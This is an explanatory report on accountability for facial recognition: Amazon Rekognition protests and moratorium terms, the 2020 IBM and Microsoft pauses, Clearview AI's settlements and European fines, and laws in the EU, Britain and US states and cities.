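"We don't have to wait to find out how these technologies will be used," the workers wrote. They based this on how police and immigration officers already behaved, whereas Andy Jassy of AWS wanted documented cases of abuse before he acted. The workers also considered themselves partly responsible, and noted that IBM's systems had helped the Nazis in the 1940s. Of their three requests, the one for a list of customers was the most modest and the hardest to refuse, since Jassy later conceded that he did not think AWS knew how many police departments used the technology.

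Amazon's management did not give way. That autumn, employees learned that the company had met ICE officials over the summer to discuss Rekognition, and they questioned Jassy about it at a staff meeting. He said "we feel really great and really strongly" about Rekognition's value to customers. Google, by contrast, had agreed earlier that year to stop analysing drone footage for the US military after workers protested.

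Amazon's workers raised the subject again in November 2026, after *The Guardian* reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war to analyse them with Rekognition. A group called Amazon Worker Intifada started a petition to end such sales (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*). The army reportedly used Rekognition to identify hostages as well as people it suspected of terrorism (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*), so the same customer may have used the tool both in a way that most people would support and in a way that many would fear.

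AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. This may protect customers' privacy, but it undermines the company's earlier assurance that it would cut off anyone who misused the product. If the report is right, however, the army had notified Amazon of the upload.

### Amazon's investors

Nineteen investment firms wrote to Amazon in June 2018 asking it to review how it marketed and sold Rekognition. They feared that police use could lead to lawsuits (Detrick, 2018, *First the ACLU Asked Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Tech to*). This fear suggests they thought Amazon might be held responsible along with the police. Amazon responded by pointing to beneficial uses, such as finding missing children.

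Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals in May 2019. The first would have stopped sales to governments unless an outside evaluation found that Rekognition "does not cause or contribute to actual or potential violations" of rights (WTVR, *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren’t going away*, 2019). It won 2.4% of the votes. The second asked only for a study of harm to civil rights and privacy, and won 27.5% (Dastin, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*, 2019).

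Amazon's board opposed both proposals, and Bezos controlled 16% of the voting rights. The organisers calculated that 37% of independent shareholders had backed the study, according to Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal, 37% of Independent Shareholders Vote*. Simply removing 16% of the votes gives a lower figure:

27.5% ÷ (1 − 0.16) = 33%

The organisers' figure would be right if Bezos's shares made up about a quarter of the votes cast, which is possible because many shareholders don't vote. On either calculation, the study proposal would have failed without his votes, and support for the ban would have stayed below 4%.

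Investors were therefore much more willing to ask about harm than to give up sales. Few products could have met the ban's standard, since almost anything sold to a police force might contribute to a "potential" violation. At a later annual meeting, a proposal for a study won 40.69% of the vote, according to PRI's *AMAZON.COM, INC*.

### Four days in June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Between 8 and 11 June three companies announced limits on their facial recognition business.

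| Company | What it announced | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | An end to its "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Systems built for a particular purpose |
| Amazon, 10 June | A one-year halt to police use | Searches for trafficking victims and missing children, and all customers other than police |
| Microsoft, 11 June | No sales to US police departments until a national law grounded in human rights | Police abroad, and US agencies that are not police departments |

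IBM (2020) went furthest in rejecting the developers' defence. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that "vendors and users" share responsibility for ensuring AI is tested for bias. He still called AI a powerful tool that could help police keep people safe. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that the company would stop researching and developing the technology as well as offering it.

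In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth £54.7 million for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. The company said this was consistent with its promise because the platform was not a general-purpose product and would not be used for mass surveillance. That reading fits the 2020 letter, which used the words "general purpose", but few people who read the headlines at the time would have expected it.

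Microsoft had no US police departments as customers, so it gave up only future sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new* (2020). In December 2018, the company had already promised not to deploy the technology where it believed police surveillance would put democratic freedoms at risk. Brad Smith again called for a law that would bind every company, warning that responsible ones might otherwise "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*.

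In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering general customers software that guesses emotion, sex and age from a face, and began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service. It still sells the service to customers it approves, but its policy excludes US police departments.

### What Amazon's pause covers

Amazon's announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, referred to police use without qualification. In May 2021 the company extended the pause indefinitely but, according to AP's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*, did not explain why.

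The moratorium in AWS's May 2026 contract terms is narrower than the one announced, covering only police departments that use "face comparison" in criminal investigations and exempting searches for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found from archived copies of the terms that the words about criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement.

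It is also unclear which agencies Amazon counts as police departments. The same terms set conditions for law enforcement agencies that compare faces in criminal investigations. Those conditions would have no purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency, so Amazon apparently allows some of them to use the feature. In January 2024 a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images. The inventory does not establish that the FBI compares faces, and Amazon said that nothing in it indicated a breach. Amazon's spokesperson did not answer Computer Weekly's question about whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies. In Britain, former employee Charles Forrest alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon had sold the service to police there during the moratorium. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric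 Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

Law enforcement agencies that do use face comparison must now follow four rules:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on an identification.
- The agency must train its staff to run the system and interpret its results.
- It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a warrant, except in an emergency.
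- It must tell the public how it uses facial recognition.

Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had drawn up new terms for police in early 2020, before the pause. The terms are stronger than its earlier, non-binding advice. But they set no similarity threshold, even though Amazon's main objection to the ACLU's test had been the threshold it used. All four duties in the terms fall on the user. Amazon continues to sell face comparison, face search and facial analysis to other customers, as AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* show.

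### Why the companies stopped

The audits alone cannot explain the pauses. Researchers had published the most damaging results by January 2019, and NIST's study followed that December. Amazon kept selling to police throughout, and Jassy had publicly defended those sales only four months before Amazon's pause, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

The lack of a federal law does not explain the timing of Amazon's pause well either, because there had been none in 2018 or 2019. But by June 2020 there was a new prospect of one. On 8 June Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have blocked real-time facial recognition on federal officers' body camera footage, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*. Amazon said it hoped the one-year pause would give Congress time to act. However, that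 provision would not have applied to a county sheriff searching old booking photographs, which was the best-known police use of Amazon's Rekognition software.

The protests fit the dates much better. All three announcements came within 17 days of Floyd's murder, and Krishna named him in his letter. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described the pause as a reversal and connected it to fears of unjust arrests at the demonstrations and to the earlier research on darker-skinned faces. The audits probably determined which companies felt the pressure. They had linked IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to racial bias two years earlier, so those names were already familiar when people began asking who supplied the police. Access Now, a digital rights group, credited years of pressure from campaigners and investors, according to the Business and Human Rights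 Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

Money must have made the decision easier. Amazon had been earning very little from Washington County, and Microsoft had no police customers to lose. Governments were important customers for NEC, Idemia and Clearview, which kept selling to them. Fortune (2020) reported that Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and predicted that the company would improve its accuracy, lobby for weak rules and then profit from them. The pause remains in place more than six years later, so she was wrong at least about how long it would last.

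### Clearview AI

Most people who have sued over wrongful arrests in the United States have sued the users of facial recognition. Robert Williams settled with Detroit, and Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing the detective who had him arrested. The Federal Trade Commission's order also applied to a user, Rite Aid, which ran the system in its shops. Plaintiffs sued Clearview, a developer, over how it made its product.

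Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites and turned the faces into templates without asking the people pictured. The defence that any tool can be used for good or bad doesn't address this lack of consent, because the company would still have taken the photographs even if every officer who used Clearview had been careful and honest.

Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and it lets individuals sue. The ACLU sued Clearview under that law in 2020. Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that the Constitution protected its right to analyse them, but a state judge refused to dismiss the case. A settlement in May 2022 bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals across the United States access to its database. Clearview also agreed not to sell to Illinois's state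 and local agencies, including police, for five years, but admitted no wrongdoing.

The settlement mostly limits who can buy Clearview's service. Clearview kept its database and could still sell to federal agencies and to police in the other 49 states. Illinois residents can ask the company to keep their faces out of search results, but only if they know about the option.

In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, for people across the country whose pictures Clearview had collected. The company could not afford a large payment, so it offered them a 23% stake, then valued at about $52 million. This means the people who complained that Clearview had exploited their faces will receive more if it sells more searches. Attorneys general from more than 20 states objected to the settlement.

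AWS's contract terms make customers responsible for obtaining any consent the same Illinois law requires. Clearview could not pass on this duty because it had gathered the photographs itself.

European regulators fined Clearview for collecting biometric data without a legal basis.

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
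| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and that European law does not apply to it, and it called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that regulators had found no way to make the company obey. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025, ruling that British law applied. Clearview was still contesting that point in September 2026.

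A supplier in one country can thus escape another country's rules even when several regulators agree that it broke them. Foreign suppliers can also escape American rules. Pressman (2021), in *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up*, observed that Clearview was at least subject to American law and publicity, whereas PimEyes then gave an address in the Seychelles.

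American agencies kept buying after the fines. ICE agreed to a $3.75 million contract in September 2025, and the border agency bought a year's access for $225,000 in February 2026.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats scraping and live scanning differently. It forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that builds or expands a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. The ban applies even if the searches would serve a good purpose, so in this case the EU has rejected the dual-use defence.

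For live scanning by police in public places, the Act bans the use and not the sale. Police may still scan crowds when this is strictly necessary to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

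A country must first pass its own law allowing these exceptions. A court or independent authority must then approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. These rules are meant to separate good uses of the same system from bad ones in advance. A typical London deployment would be unlikely to qualify, because police use it to search for a long list of people wanted for theft and breaches of bail as well as for serious crimes.

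Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and since that August regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not apply to military or national security uses. It also makes developers of recognition systems that remain legal, including retrospective search, responsible for the quality of their training data and for stating how accurate the product is. Under these duties, unequal errors count as a fault in the product rather than a misuse of it. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

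### Britain's planned law

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. In the most important British ruling, in August 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff. The judges thought officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

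The court also ruled that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether the software was biased. Checking would have been difficult, since the manufacturer kept details of its training data secret. The court said that this commercial secrecy was understandable but did not release the force from its duty. The ruling held the force legally responsible as the software's user, but it also gave police a reason to refuse software from a developer that would not let anyone test it.

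The Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework in December 2025 and announced safeguards and an independent watchdog in November 2026. So far the plan mainly covers when police may use the technology and who oversees them, which reflects the developers' view that the user needs controlling. If the watchdog sets standards for accuracy and bias, it will in effect regulate the software too.

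Police have pressed on with facial recognition without waiting for the law. In August 2026, eight organisations asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned introduction of live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

### American bans and their reversal

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban did not restrict businesses, residents or federal officers at the airport, and a developer in the city could still sell the technology to anyone else. Within months the board had to amend the ban because its wording barred the city from giving staff phones that unlock with a face.

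By May 2021, 15 cities and towns and two states had banned police use of facial recognition (ACLU, 2021). Several of these bans did not last. Virginia replaced its ban in July 2022 with a law that permits many searches, and the same month New Orleans began to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Some police avoided the bans that remained. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco's officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times. These events partly support Hartzog and Selinger's prediction that limits would be hard to keep, although most of the cities on the ACLU's list have not repealed their bans.

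States and cities have chosen quite different targets.

| Law | Whom or what it binds | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | Users, both the city and private businesses | No facial recognition by the city, or by businesses in places open to the public |
| Washington State, 2020 | Public agencies and their suppliers | Suppliers must let outsiders test the software for accuracy and bias |
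| Virginia, 2022 | Police and the product | Police may use only software that scored at least 98% in a NIST test |
| Maryland, 2024 | Police | Searches only for serious crimes, and no arrest on a match alone |

Maryland's law places no restrictions on the developer. It requires police to treat a match as only a lead, which is what the industry says it is, and forbids what detectives did to Williams and, allegedly, to Osorio.

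Washington's law comes closest to the shared responsibility that Krishna described. It requires suppliers to let outside researchers test their services, so a supplier can't claim that its cloud service is impossible to test, as Amazon once told NIST. The bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, and Brad Smith praised the law. The ACLU had wanted a moratorium instead. Its suspicion is understandable, since a Microsoft employee was writing rules for Microsoft's market, but most of Amazon's critics had been asking for the testing requirement.

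Virginia's standard is weaker than it seems. It requires the software to recognise the right person 98% of the time, which limits missed matches but not false ones. The law also requires performance to vary only minimally between demographic groups. However, a good NIST score is a weak guide to how the software performs in searches with poor pictures.

Congress has not passed a general law on facial recognition, six years after Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for one. On 25 September 2026, five Democrats, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems. It would also withhold some grants from states that do not pass similar bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). An agency could use such a system only if Congress had explicitly authorised it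 (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

The bill would bind government users and so take away many of the developers' largest customers. Agencies usually buy a system before lawmakers debate it, and the bill would reverse that order. It would not help a shopper misidentified by a private company's cameras. In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed a City Council bill that would ban facial recognition in places such as shops and theatres, according to S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance.
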